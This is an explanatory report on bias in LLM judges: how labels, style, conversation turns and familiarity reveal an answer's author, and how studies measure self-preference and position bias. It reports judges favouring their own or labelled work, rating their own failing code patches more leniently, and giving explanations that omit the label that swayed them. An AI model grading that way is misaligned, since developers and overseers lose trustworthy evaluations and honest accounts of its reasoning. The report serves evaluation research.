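# How a grader learns which AI model wrote an answer, and how to measure and remove each source of bias

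## How the author of an answer can become known to the grader

Developers evaluate AI language models largely by grading their answers. The grader may be a person, but it is often a language model, sometimes the same one that wrote the answer. The author's identity, or what the grader believes it to be, can affect the grade, even though this practice assumes that the grade reflects only the answer.

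In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had three chatbots (OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) write a short blog post for each of ten titles. Each chatbot then chose the best post for every title. Claude chose its own post 46.7% of the time when the posts had no names attached, and 60% of the time when each post carried its true author's name. When the researchers put the name Gemini on Claude's posts, the figure fell to 18.48%. The posts were the same throughout, so their wording cannot explain these differences. In that last condition, however, ChatGPT's posts carried the name Claude, so the fall probably reflects both a penalty for the name Gemini and a bonus for the name Claude. Thirty posts and three models are also weak evidence for a general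 rule.

### What an LLM judge does

In this report, a grader is a person or model that scores or ranks an answer, and the author model is the model that produced the answer. An LLM judge is a large language model used as a grader. It doesn't need to be specially built. Someone writes a prompt containing the question, one or more answers and instructions on what to reward, and the model replies with a verdict, usually with a few sentences of justification.

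Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described the basic formats. In single-answer grading, the judge gives one answer a score. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either format can include a reference solution, which helps where the judge is weak. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference. The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of models, and eight models already make 28 pairs per question. Single scores tend to shift when the judge model changes. A judge can also rank a whole list. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave each judge eight answers to a clinical question at once and asked for scores from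 0 to 5 on five criteria, then a ranking from best to worst without ties.

Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many questions have no answer key for a simple program to check against. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three LLM judges made 4,806 assessments of scientific work, opening the output files as they went, for $996.99, or about 21 cents each.

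### Labels, style cues and prompt artefacts

A leakage channel is a route by which information about the author model reaches the grader. The most obvious one is a label, an explicit statement of authorship such as the model names in the blog-post experiment. A label doesn't have to name a model; *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used only the phrases "your own selection" and "another language model". *BiasScope* (2026) uses "compassion fade", a term borrowed from psychology, for when a judge treats identical content differently depending on whether it carries a famous model name or an anonymous identifier.

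Showing a grader the name of the model that wrote an answer does not always change the grade. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026), the effect varied with the topic and the judge. Two judges, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 32B, scored the model Sarvam M higher on questions about the "chip war" when they could see which model had answered. The p-values were 0.025 and 0.043, so these differences could be due to chance if many pairings were tested.

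Blind evaluation means withholding the labels that tell graders which model wrote each answer. Chatbot Arena, a public website that Zheng and colleagues describe, does this with human graders. Users question two anonymous models and vote before seeing their names. Graders can still learn which model wrote an answer in ways that don't depend on labels.

A style cue is a feature of an answer's form that is typical of one model, such as a favourite phrase, frequent bullet points or a characteristic length. Brueckner and colleagues removed every model name from the material their judges saw, but warned that writing style remained. Style cues are hard to study because their effect can be confused with a judge's taste. For example, a long answer may suggest to a judge that a certain model wrote it, or the judge may simply like long answers. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by placing a rephrased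 copy of each answer's list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Among the newer judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026), three favoured longer answers, Claude slightly favoured shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A model that usually writes long answers would therefore gain under some judges and lose under others, even if none of them could tell which model wrote the text.

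Prompt artefacts are features of the material surrounding an answer, such as a slot in a list, a conversation turn, a file name or metadata, that can differ between author models. A chat transcript alternates between the user's turns and the assistant's, and the assistant's turns normally contain the model's own earlier output. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate a piece of computer code that appeared in either a user's turn or an assistant's turn. The models tended to rate the same code as more correct and less risky in the assistant's turn. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve code that it had written under the influence of a planted malicious instruction. Telling the model that it had written the code typically changed the rating by less than half a point out of ten. The effect of the assistant's turn was strongest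 when the model had written the code, so the layout of the prompt does not seem to be the only cause.

Directory names, company names and prices can also reveal which model or company produced an answer. Brueckner and colleagues replaced directory names with meaningless identifiers and blacked out company names in the models' text. They also withheld the cost per token (a word or part of a word), because prices differ enough between companies to identify the vendor.

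### Familiar text

A grader can also favour one author's answers without identifying the author. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token of a text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, measures how unexpected the text is to the model. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Text with low perplexity is familiar to the model.

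*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) traces judges' preference for their own answers to this kind of familiarity. A model writes text to which it assigns high probability, so a judge that favors familiar text will favor its own answers and any that resemble them, including answers from other models with similar training data. Familiarity is therefore not strictly a leakage channel, and an evaluator can remove every clue to authorship without reducing this bias.

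### The grader's relation to the author

The author's identity can affect a grade in two ways. First, what a grader learns about the author can influence any grader. For example, a person who admires a certain company may give its model a higher grade after seeing the name. Second, the grader's own relation to the author can affect the grade even when the answer is unlabeled. An LLM judge may be the model that wrote the answer, a model from the same developer or lineage, or an unrelated model. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's answers higher than their quality warrants, and same-family preference is the same tendency towards answers from related models. Neither term implies self-recognition, which is a model's ability to tell its own text from that of others.

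Ansari and colleagues measured the second way with names hidden. For each answer, they compared the rank given by its own model with the average rank given by the seven other judges. In a list of eight, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions closer to the top on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own 2.94 positions closer. When the researchers repeated 200 of the 620 questions with names showing, the gap went from 1.24 to 1.15, so most of the preference in that experiment evidently did not depend on a label.

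Chae and colleagues isolated the first way. They paired a judge's own items with items from another model that the judge had scored almost equally in blind grading, then varied the labels. Items labelled "your own" scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than items labelled "another language model". The true source made a difference of only 0.02 points, so a judge can favour another model's answer when it is falsely labelled as the judge's own.

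Evidence that judges favor models from their own family is less settled. Ansari and colleagues found that judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did, but that average includes each judge's own answers, so it doesn't isolate a family effect. In K-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while both other judges ranked it fourth. Brueckner and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this reflects family recognition or an honest disagreement about quality. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent family advantage. In that study, a Gemini judge gave GPT-5.4's descriptions an average score of 0.58, while the GPT-5.4 judge gave the same descriptions 0.48.

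### Leaks and confounds

A leak carries information about the author, whereas a confound only coincides with one author. Suppose an evaluator always shows model X's answer first and the judge has position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the list. Model X will gain even though the judge knows nothing about it.

An answer can gain a lot from its position or label. Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of similar answers by running GPT-3.5 twice, so both answers in a pair had the same author. Claude-v1 still chose whichever came first in 75% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 30%. Renaming the two assistants in the prompt changed Claude-v1's choices sharply, which suggests that it was also biased toward the name "Assistant A". That name doesn't identify the author, but if one model's answers had always carried it, the bias would have looked like favouritism toward that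 model.

To fix a leak, the evaluator has to hide or neutralise the information, whereas a confound can be fixed by breaking the coincidence, for instance by judging each pair in both orders or by shuffling the list, as Ansari and colleagues did. A confound can become a leak during an evaluation, however. A human grader who works through hundreds of pairs with the answers in a fixed order may notice that the first answer always has the same voice, and from then on its position helps the grader identify the author.

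### When a preference for one's own answers is correct

The most troublesome confound is the quality confound, the error of counting a preference for better answers as a preference for their author. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions and prefers its own on 70. If an answer key shows that its own answers were better on exactly those 70, the judge has made no mistake, and the 70% reflects its skill as an author.

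Now suppose that, according to the key, the judge's answer was better on only 55 of the 100 questions. The judge chose its own answer on 50 of those 55, and also on 20 of the 45 where the rival's was better. The preference rate is again 70%, but this time 20 of the judge's 70 wins are undeserved, partly offset by 5 deserved wins that it passed over.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, put this into a formula. Let *a* be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is truly better, *r* the share of those on which it chooses its own answer, and *u* the share of the remaining questions on which it also chooses its own answer. Then

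net bias = (1 − *a*) × *u* − *a* × (1 − *r*)

The first term measures "unearned credit" and the second measures deserved wins that the judge missed. In the second example the terms are 0.20 and 0.05, so the net bias is 0.15. The terms can also cancel. Suppose a judge's own answer is better on 70 of 100 questions. If it picks its own answer on 60 of those 70 and on 10 of the other 30, its net bias is zero, even though it chose its own inferior answer a third of the time. Even *u* has to be interpreted carefully, because a judge that chose at random would pick its own inferior answer half the time without favouring either side.

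Most answers that people want graded have no answer key, so researchers use other graders as the standard or correct statistically for quality. The results of Ansari and colleagues show why a win rate alone doesn't measure a grader's bias toward its own answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the outside judges also ranked Opus first. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the competing ones. Its answers were the weakest of the eight, yet it placed them 0.32 positions higher than the outside judges did.

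### The early claims and their qualifications

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues raised the suspicion that models favour their own answers, which they called "self-enhancement bias". Compared with human graders, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers concluded that their data could not determine whether the bias existed. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) made the stronger claim that judges can recognise their own text, and that the better they recognise it, the more they favour it.

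Later work has qualified both. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with verifiable answers and found that much of the time when stronger models preferred their own answers, those answers were objectively better. Judges still sometimes favoured their own wrong answers, particularly on questions they were bad at answering. According to Chae and colleagues, Roytburg and colleagues attribute roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about which answer is better. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still reports that models that handle both images and text give their own output higher scores, but a difference in average scores cannot by itself separate favouritism from merit.

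Chae and colleagues found no self-preference in blind judges after excluding two that barely distinguished good from bad and adjusting for quality and each judge's severity. Ansari and colleagues held each answer fixed and found self-preference in all eight of their blind judges. The two results may be compatible, because the judges in the first study scored selections from a fixed pool of pre-written story ideas and so read no model's prose, while those in the second read full answers. If that difference explains the results, self-preference in blind judges is largely a response to the text itself.

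## Experiments that change only the stated author

Labels are the easiest leakage channel to isolate, because the researcher writes them. A researcher can show a judge the same answer twice, changing only the stated author. A judge's grades vary from run to run, so a single changed grade means little, but if the grade moves consistently over many such trials, the stated author caused the change.

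### The label swap

The simplest version shows the judge one answer under two labels. This measures how much the label changes the judgment, but it can't show whether the judge also responds to something in the real author's text. To test that, researchers cross the stated author with the true one. In a study of self-preference, the judge sees its own answers and another model's, each labeled once as "your own" and once as another model's.

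When an evaluation shows only the true author of each answer, the label, the text and the quality of the answer all change together. If a judge scores its own answers higher, any of the three could be the cause. Showing the same answers under false labels changes the stated author while keeping the text and quality fixed.

Chae and colleagues analysed an experiment of this kind with a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates effects shared by the whole dataset while giving each judge and each graded item its own average level:

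score = *b* + *L* × label + *A* × actual + *I* × (label × actual) + judge + item

"Label" is 1 when the prompt attributes the item to the judge and 0 when it attributes it to another model. "Actual" is coded the same way for the true author. *b* is the expected score of another model's item with a correct label. *L* is the change in that score when the researcher relabels the item as the judge's own. *A* is the difference in expected score between the judge's own items and another model's when both carry the "other" label. *I*, the interaction, is the extra effect of the "own" label on items the judge produced. *I* would be positive if the judge checked labels against the text and discounted false ones, and near zero if it accepted every label.

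The last two terms account for differences unrelated to authorship. The judge term captures how harsh or lenient each judge is, and the item term captures how high or low each item tends to score whatever its label.

### Ten judges and a pool of story ideas

Chae and colleagues kept each model's writing style out of the comparison by having models choose from 200 ready-made narrative constraints, each a sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. They asked each of ten models 30 times to pick the 20 constraints most useful for a single story, which produced 300 sets. The models wrote no stories, but a simple classifier that compared each set with its five nearest neighbours still identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

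The same ten models then judged every set, scoring it from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how far the ideas depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story would be worth telling). In the blind experiment, each judge scored all 300 sets three times.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average than everyone else's. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also placed Kimi's sets among the best. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own sets 0.90 points lower than the rest. To separate merit from favouritism, the researchers fitted a second mixed-effects model with one coefficient for whether a set was the judge's own and separate average levels for each judge, selecting model and set. The level for the selecting model accounts for how highly the judges in general scored Kimi's sets, so only the extra points Kimi gave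 them count as self-preference.

With all ten judges included, the self-preference coefficient was +0.181 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.23). Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, it fell to +0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06). Those two judges barely distinguished between sets, putting at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores in every category. A judge that gives almost everything the same high score will seem to favour its own work if other judges mark that work down.

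Dropping judges can remove an artefact, but it can also hide an effect, so Chae and colleagues reran the analysis with all ten judges and let the self-preference effect differ between them. The estimate stayed at +0.181, but the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, which includes zero. The effect had a standard deviation of 0.41 points across judges, which is large on a seven-point scale. The blind result therefore applies to the average, and some of these judges may well favour their own selections while others mark theirs down.

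### Separating the label from the selection

For the labelled experiment, the researchers paired one of a judge's own sets with a set from another model. They accepted a pair only if that judge's blind scores for the two sets were within 0.25 points overall and within one point in each category. Each judge had 40 pairs. It saw one set at a time and scored it three times under each label. These were the average scores:

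| | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own selection | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model's selection | 4.91 | 4.48 |

In this table, *L* is 4.91 − 4.48 = 0.43 and *A* is 4.50 − 4.48 = 0.02. The label raised scores by 0.42 points on the judge's own selections and 0.43 on another model's, so *I* is −0.01. Only *L* was statistically significant. Honest labels alone would have produced scores of 4.92 and 4.48, and the gap of 0.44 would have looked like the judge preferring its own work. The false labels show that almost all of the gap came from the label.

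The researchers chose pairs that the judge had already scored alike, so the near-zero value of *A* mainly confirms that the matching worked. It is not evidence that judges are indifferent to their own selections in general.

A gap of 0.43 could arise because judges add points for their own work, because they take points off for another model's, or both. Labelled scores alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so Chae and colleagues used the blind scores as a neutral baseline. If a judge gave a set 4.6 without a label, 4.8 as "your own" and 4.3 as "another language model", the "your own" label raised the score by 0.2 and the other label lowered it by 0.3.

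Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for selections labeled as another model's. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, raised its scores by 0.30 under its own label and lowered them by 0.34 under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised scores under their own label without reliably lowering them under the other, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for others. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels. On average, the ten judges raised scores by about 0.15 points under their own label and lowered them by about 0.28 under the other, so the penalty for other models made up roughly two thirds of the gap.

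That split is less certain than the gap itself. Besides the label, only the labelled prompt included a statement that someone had chosen the constraints as the most useful for writing one story. This extra context could shift scores by itself, which is consistent with the lower scores Llama 4 Maverick gave under both labels. The comparison between the two labels doesn't have this problem, because the statement appeared with both.

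Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled experiment with 90 research proposals written by the same ten models, to see whether the effect extended to ordinary prose. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, first rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.196, novelty by 0.244 and excitement by 0.206. It lowered feasibility by 0.116 and made no significant difference to expected effectiveness. The overall effect was about 2% of the available range, compared with 7% for the story ideas. The lower feasibility scores count against the simple explanation that a judge favours whatever is labelled as its own.

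These results matter most for systems that openly ask a model to assess its own draft before revising it. The label is true in these systems, so nobody would consider it a prompt error, but it can still raise the score. Many systems only imply the author, for instance through the conversation turn in which an answer appears.

### When the label is a model's name

The label "Your own selection" identifies only the judge's relation to the author, but a name such as Claude or Gemini also has a reputation. The blog-post experiment by Saraf and colleagues used real names, and its results for Gemini show how strongly reputation can work against self-preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose its own post as the best 45.3% of the time when the posts had no names, but only 11.32% of the time when they had their true names. When the researchers put Claude's name on Gemini's posts, the figure rose to 51.35%.

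In this condition, Gemini preferred posts that carried a competitor's name, which doesn't fit Saraf and colleagues' description of the judges as favouring posts they believed to be their own. A better explanation is that all three judges associated "Claude" with good writing and "Gemini" with worse writing. With true names, Claude never chose a Gemini post and ChatGPT-4o chose one 1.34% of the time.

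Claude preferred its own posts more strongly under true names. This may have been partly self-preference, but the other judges also preferred posts with Claude's name on them, so Claude's results can't separate the two influences. Claude's posts gained slightly over the blind condition even when the researchers attributed them to ChatGPT, reaching 54.15%. The judge had to pick one winner per title, so a penalty for the post labelled Gemini shifts votes to the other two.

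Saraf and colleagues also had the judges rate each post from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. Converted to percentages, the ratings changed by at most 12 points, compared with up to 50 points for the votes. Names affected the informativeness ratings most and the conciseness ratings hardly at all. The study reports no significance tests, but the contrast between votes and ratings makes sense. If two posts deserve 8.1 and 8.0, adding 0.2 to the weaker one barely changes its rating but reverses the vote.

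### Why the labels have to be reversed

Comparing a labelled condition with a blind one does not by itself show that judges respond to what the label says. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had one language model write two summaries of the same document, then labelled one as written by an LLM and the other as produced by a traditional summarising program. Two human annotators independently compared a sample of 100 pairs and found no clear winner in 94 and 92 of them, respectively. The judges were five small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

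Without labels, and with an ordinary prompt that asked for a verdict and a brief reason, the judges chose summary 1 in 46% to 55% of 1,000 comparisons. When the labels attributed summary 1 to an LLM and summary 2 to the traditional program, they chose summary 1 in 75% to 100%. This looks like a powerful preference for text by language models. The researchers then reversed the labels:

| Judge | No labels | Summary 1 labelled LLM | Summary 1 labelled traditional |
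|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages show how often each judge chose summary 1. If the judges had been favouring the LLM label, most of their choices should have moved to summary 2 when the labels were swapped. The percentage did not change for three judges, and it fell by 10 and 20 points for the others. Tapwal and colleagues interpret the persistent preference for summary 1 as label anchoring, but these results fit better with a preference for the first slot that emerges once any label is present. The researchers shuffled the order of the texts, which prevents one text from benefiting repeatedly but does not stop a judge from favouring a slot.

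Placebo badges, which looked credible but carried no information about quality, had similar effects. Mistral-7B again chose summary 1 every time, while Qwen2.5-7B switched to summary 2 in 77% of comparisons. A researcher who compared only blind judging with true labels would therefore have reported a large preference for LLM text, but swapping the labels removes most of that preference. Chae and colleagues avoid position bias by showing one item at a time.

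Tapwal and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which the two summaries were identical and only the labels differed. The judges declared a tie in 976 to 987 of 1,000 cases and split the rest about evenly. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can easily detect that two texts are identical, and a tie in that case doesn't rule out that the labels influence judgments of texts that differ.

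Changing the prompt removed most of the effect. In a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each summary with supporting quotations, then scored the summaries from those notes alone, and only then gave a verdict. When labels were shown, whether true or reversed, it declared ties in 82% to 93% of comparisons and split its remaining choices almost equally. The ties were probably correct, since the human annotators often saw no clear winner. Asking the judge to consider a list of criteria without first committing to notes was much less effective, and judges still strongly favoured summary 1. The study gives no confidence intervals, and its judges are far smaller than the models developers now use for important evaluations.

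### What judges give as their reasons

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading a judge's explanations can reveal label bias, using six judges that included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Each judge compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language answers to factual questions, and 100 pairs from LitBench, a collection of creative writing. The researchers attached invented statements about who had produced each answer, then swapped the statements and measured how much more often an answer won under one label than the other.

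Judges favoured answers labelled as human over the same answers labelled as LLM-written, and ranked those labelled as from an "unknown source" last. On the factual questions, GPT-4o favoured answers attributed to a "human expert" over those from an unknown source by 18 percentage points, and answers attributed to an ordinary human by 7 points. Yet the judges mentioned the stated source in no more than 2% of their explanations, and most judges never mentioned it.

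The judges did mention some labels. When the labels described the authors as educated or uneducated, Qwen3-235B mentioned this in 76% of its explanations for the factual questions. It also mentioned authors' ethnicity in 46% of them, although ethnicity labels had almost no effect on its verdicts. A judge can therefore cite a label that barely affected its verdict while leaving out one that changed it. The explanations in this study were short, which leaves less room for a full account, but developers usually ask for short explanations too.

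A label can also influence an explanation that doesn't mention it. Tapwal and colleagues took cases where false labels had left the verdict unchanged and compared the meaning of each explanation with descriptions of the two supposed sources. By this automatic measure, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations leaned toward the source favoured by the label, compared with 10% or less for three of the other judges.

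The preference for human authors makes the results of Chae and colleagues harder to interpret. The label "another language model" identifies the author as both someone else and a machine. Judges might penalise it partly because the work is machine-made, which "your own selection" suggests less directly. Adding a third label, such as "another person's selection", would help separate these explanations. If judges penalised that label equally, the distinction between self and other would be the likelier cause.

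### Tests of Claude and of coding agents

Anthropic tests whether its Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when the prompt attributes it to Claude. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of the system card (the developer's account of a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview, the bias was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.7 also covers self-preference, so the company seems to track the issue across releases.

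Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, a small study of coding agents, found no meaningful favouritism in grading. Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.3 running in OpenAI's Codex graded 25 pieces of Python code of varying quality, which the researchers randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Claude graded code attributed to Claude and to Codex about equally. Codex graded code attributed to Codex slightly higher than code attributed to Claude. Both gave their highest grades to code attributed to a human, which is consistent with the preference that Marioriyad and colleagues observed.

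When asked to design an evaluation system with any model as the judge, the same agents almost always chose one from their own company. Claude did so in 92% of cases even when the prompt recommended a competitor. When the researchers called the same Claude model directly, without the instructions that Claude Code adds, the figure dropped to 7%. A model that recommends itself for a job doesn't necessarily give its own work a better grade. The surrounding software can also account for most of what looks like a model's own preference.

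### Why the results disagree

The wording of the label explains some of the disagreement. The label "your own" can produce self-preference in any judge that understands the phrase, whereas a model name can do so only if the judge recognises it as its own, and even then the name's reputation may affect the grade more than the fact that it is the judge's own. Chae and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave higher scores to selections labelled as its own, while Saraf and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was biased against posts labelled Gemini. The models and tasks differ, but a judge could both favour work labelled as its own and mark down work labelled with its brand name. Not knowing their own names is unlikely to explain why the coding agents graded even-handedly, because they were running inside products that supply this information.

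Label effects look larger in forced choices than in scores. The votes and ratings came from the same judges and the same posts, so the choice of model or topic can't explain why votes changed by 50 points and ratings by 12. Even a small bias in scores can matter, because a bonus of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale can decide which of two nearly tied models a developer reports as the winner. But rankings don't always show a large effect. In the medical rankings that Ansari and colleagues studied, showing the names barely changed self-preference.

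The third difference is between matters of taste and work that a judge can check. The best evidence comes from Marioriyad and colleagues, who used the same judges and labels on both kinds of material. Swapping the human and LLM labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 6 points on factual answers and 16 on creative writing. For Qwen3-235B, the shifts were 7 and 25 points. Chae and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern. The "own" label added 0.53 points for originality but only 0.29 for coherence, which a judge can partly check by looking for contradictions. The pattern is not neat, though, because tellability is as subjective as originality but rose by only 0.32 points.

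Judges showed no favouritism when grading code, which fits this explanation because a judge can trace what a program does. But 25 pieces of code are too few to rule out an effect as small as the one in Anthropic's test, and no experiment has yet had the same judges grade both checkable and subjective work labelled "your own".

Newer models may also be less susceptible, as the comparison between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview suggests. But all ten judges in Chae and colleagues' study were recent models, and every one scored selections higher under "your own" than under "another language model". For Claude Opus 4.7 the difference was about 0.30 points on the seven-point scale, or 5% of the range. The upper limit in *Section 4b* for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is about 2%. The model's version, the phrase and the material all changed between those tests, so the larger figure can't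 be attributed to any one of these changes.

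## Experiments that change only the prompt around the answer

An evaluator can delete a file name or a price from a prompt, but the answer has to appear somewhere. It occupies a conversation turn and often a position in a list, and it may sit beside example verdicts, a reference answer or a list of marking criteria. Researchers test how these surroundings affect a grade by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the rest of the prompt.

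### Whose turn the answer appears in

The assistant turns in a chat normally contain the judge's own earlier output. The software that sends the conversation can write text into these turns, which is called prefilling, so a researcher can present any answer as the judge's earlier work without saying so. The same answer placed in a user turn appears to be someone else's.

Khullar and colleagues asked judges to rate code patches, which are proposed changes to a program, in three layouts. In the fresh-context layout, the patch appeared in a user turn as "a proposed code patch". In the previous-turn layout, it appeared in an assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating of the patch above. In the same-turn layout, a single request told the model to write a patch and then rate it in one reply. All three layouts used the same scoring guide. The bugs came from SWE-bench, a collection of real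 software bugs, each with tests that show whether a patch works. The researchers kept only bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that wrong but plausible patches would be common.

The researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated passing from failing patches. This is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen passing patch higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and a judge that guesses has 0.5.

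When judges rated their own patches in a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99, so they put about 1 in 100 pairs of a passing and a failing patch in the wrong order. It fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn layout and 0.89 in the same-turn layout, or about 8 and 11 pairs in 100. It fell because the extra points went mainly to patches that failed the tests. Adding one point to every patch would have left the AUROC unchanged, since it depends only on the order of the ratings. An evaluator could subtract a uniform bonus like that, but can't correct the uneven one without already knowing which patches are wrong.

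The layout alone did not cause the fall. When the patches came from another source, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn layouts. This comparison is somewhat doubtful because the paper's text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, while the caption of the matching graph describes GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the judge changed along with the source of the patches. A larger grid, in which models rated their own and one another's patches, supports the same conclusion, since the inflation was concentrated where judge and author were the same model.

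Ten models rated the harmfulness of supplied essays that they had not just written. Putting the essay in the assistant's turn made the average rating more favourable for only three of them. The shifts ranged from 0.74 points in the essay's favour for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3 27B.

An explicit claim of authorship typically moved ratings by less than half a point. This is consistent with a small label effect like the one Chae and colleagues found, but it doesn't explain the much larger shifts that occurred when the patch appeared as the judge's own earlier output. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before rating did not consistently reduce the larger shifts.

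This artefact would favour one model in a benchmark where the judge grades its own answers in the conversation where it wrote them, but sees its competitors' answers pasted into a user turn. Copying every answer into a fresh context removes the difference. To check for the problem, an evaluator has to use answers the judge has just written, because a test on a fixed set of supplied answers can miss it.

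### Position bias and its repair

Even a mild position bias can decide a comparison between two models. Suppose models X and Y give equally good answers to 100 questions, and a judge picks the first answer in each pair 60% of the time. If X's answer always comes first, X wins 60 to 40 and appears to be the better model.

Suppose X wins 60% of the time when its answer comes first and 40% when it comes second. If the evaluator tosses a coin to order each pair, X's expected win rate is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 50%. But the coin may land unevenly. If X comes first on 60 of 100 questions, its expected win rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Judging every pair in both orders removes this imbalance, because X then comes first once per pair. It also shows which verdicts depend on the order, though it doubles the number of judgments.

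Many verdicts depend on the order of the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small or inexpensive judges on 1,120 pairs of answers. The verdict should have reversed when the two answers swapped places, but it did not in 76.2% of cases for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B-Instruct and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The preferred slot also varies between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 pairs of summaries when their order was swapped. It chose the second slot both times in 794 of those pairs and the first slot both times in only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had only 142 order-dependent verdicts, and they were less concentrated in one slot. An evaluator therefore can't correct for position by applying the same discount to the first answer for every judge.

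An answer's position can also distort tests of other biases. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a study of judges that compare computer code, added cues to the prompt that had nothing to do with the code's quality. For the judge Qwen3-4B, several cues raised accuracy when the correct answer was in one of the two slots and lowered it when the correct answer was in the other. A researcher who always put the correct answer in the same slot could have reported a harmful cue as a helpful one.

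### Why averaging both orders shrinks a preference

Showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders is fair to the two writers, but it makes the judge's preferences look weaker than they are. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, examined this using data that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. Five models each described the same products, research papers and films. Each model then chose between a model's description and a human's, with every pair shown in both orders.

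For 27 runs, the data include how often the judge chose the description listed first. The rate ranged from 11%, when GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries, to 92%, when Llama 3.1 70B judged Mixtral's product descriptions. It varied even when GPT-3.5 judged the same set of film summaries twice in one day, choosing the first description 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other.

Żatuchin then separated pairs in which the judge chose the same description in both orders from pairs in which it chose the same slot. Position decided between 8% and 84% of the pairs, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. Whenever position decides a pair, each description wins once, so the pair contributes a share of exactly one half. The observed share is therefore

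observed share = *d* × 0.5 + (1 − *d*) × *c*

where *d* is the proportion of pairs that position decides and *c* is the share that the model's text wins among the rest. As *d* rises, the observed share moves towards 0.5, whatever the judge thinks of the text.

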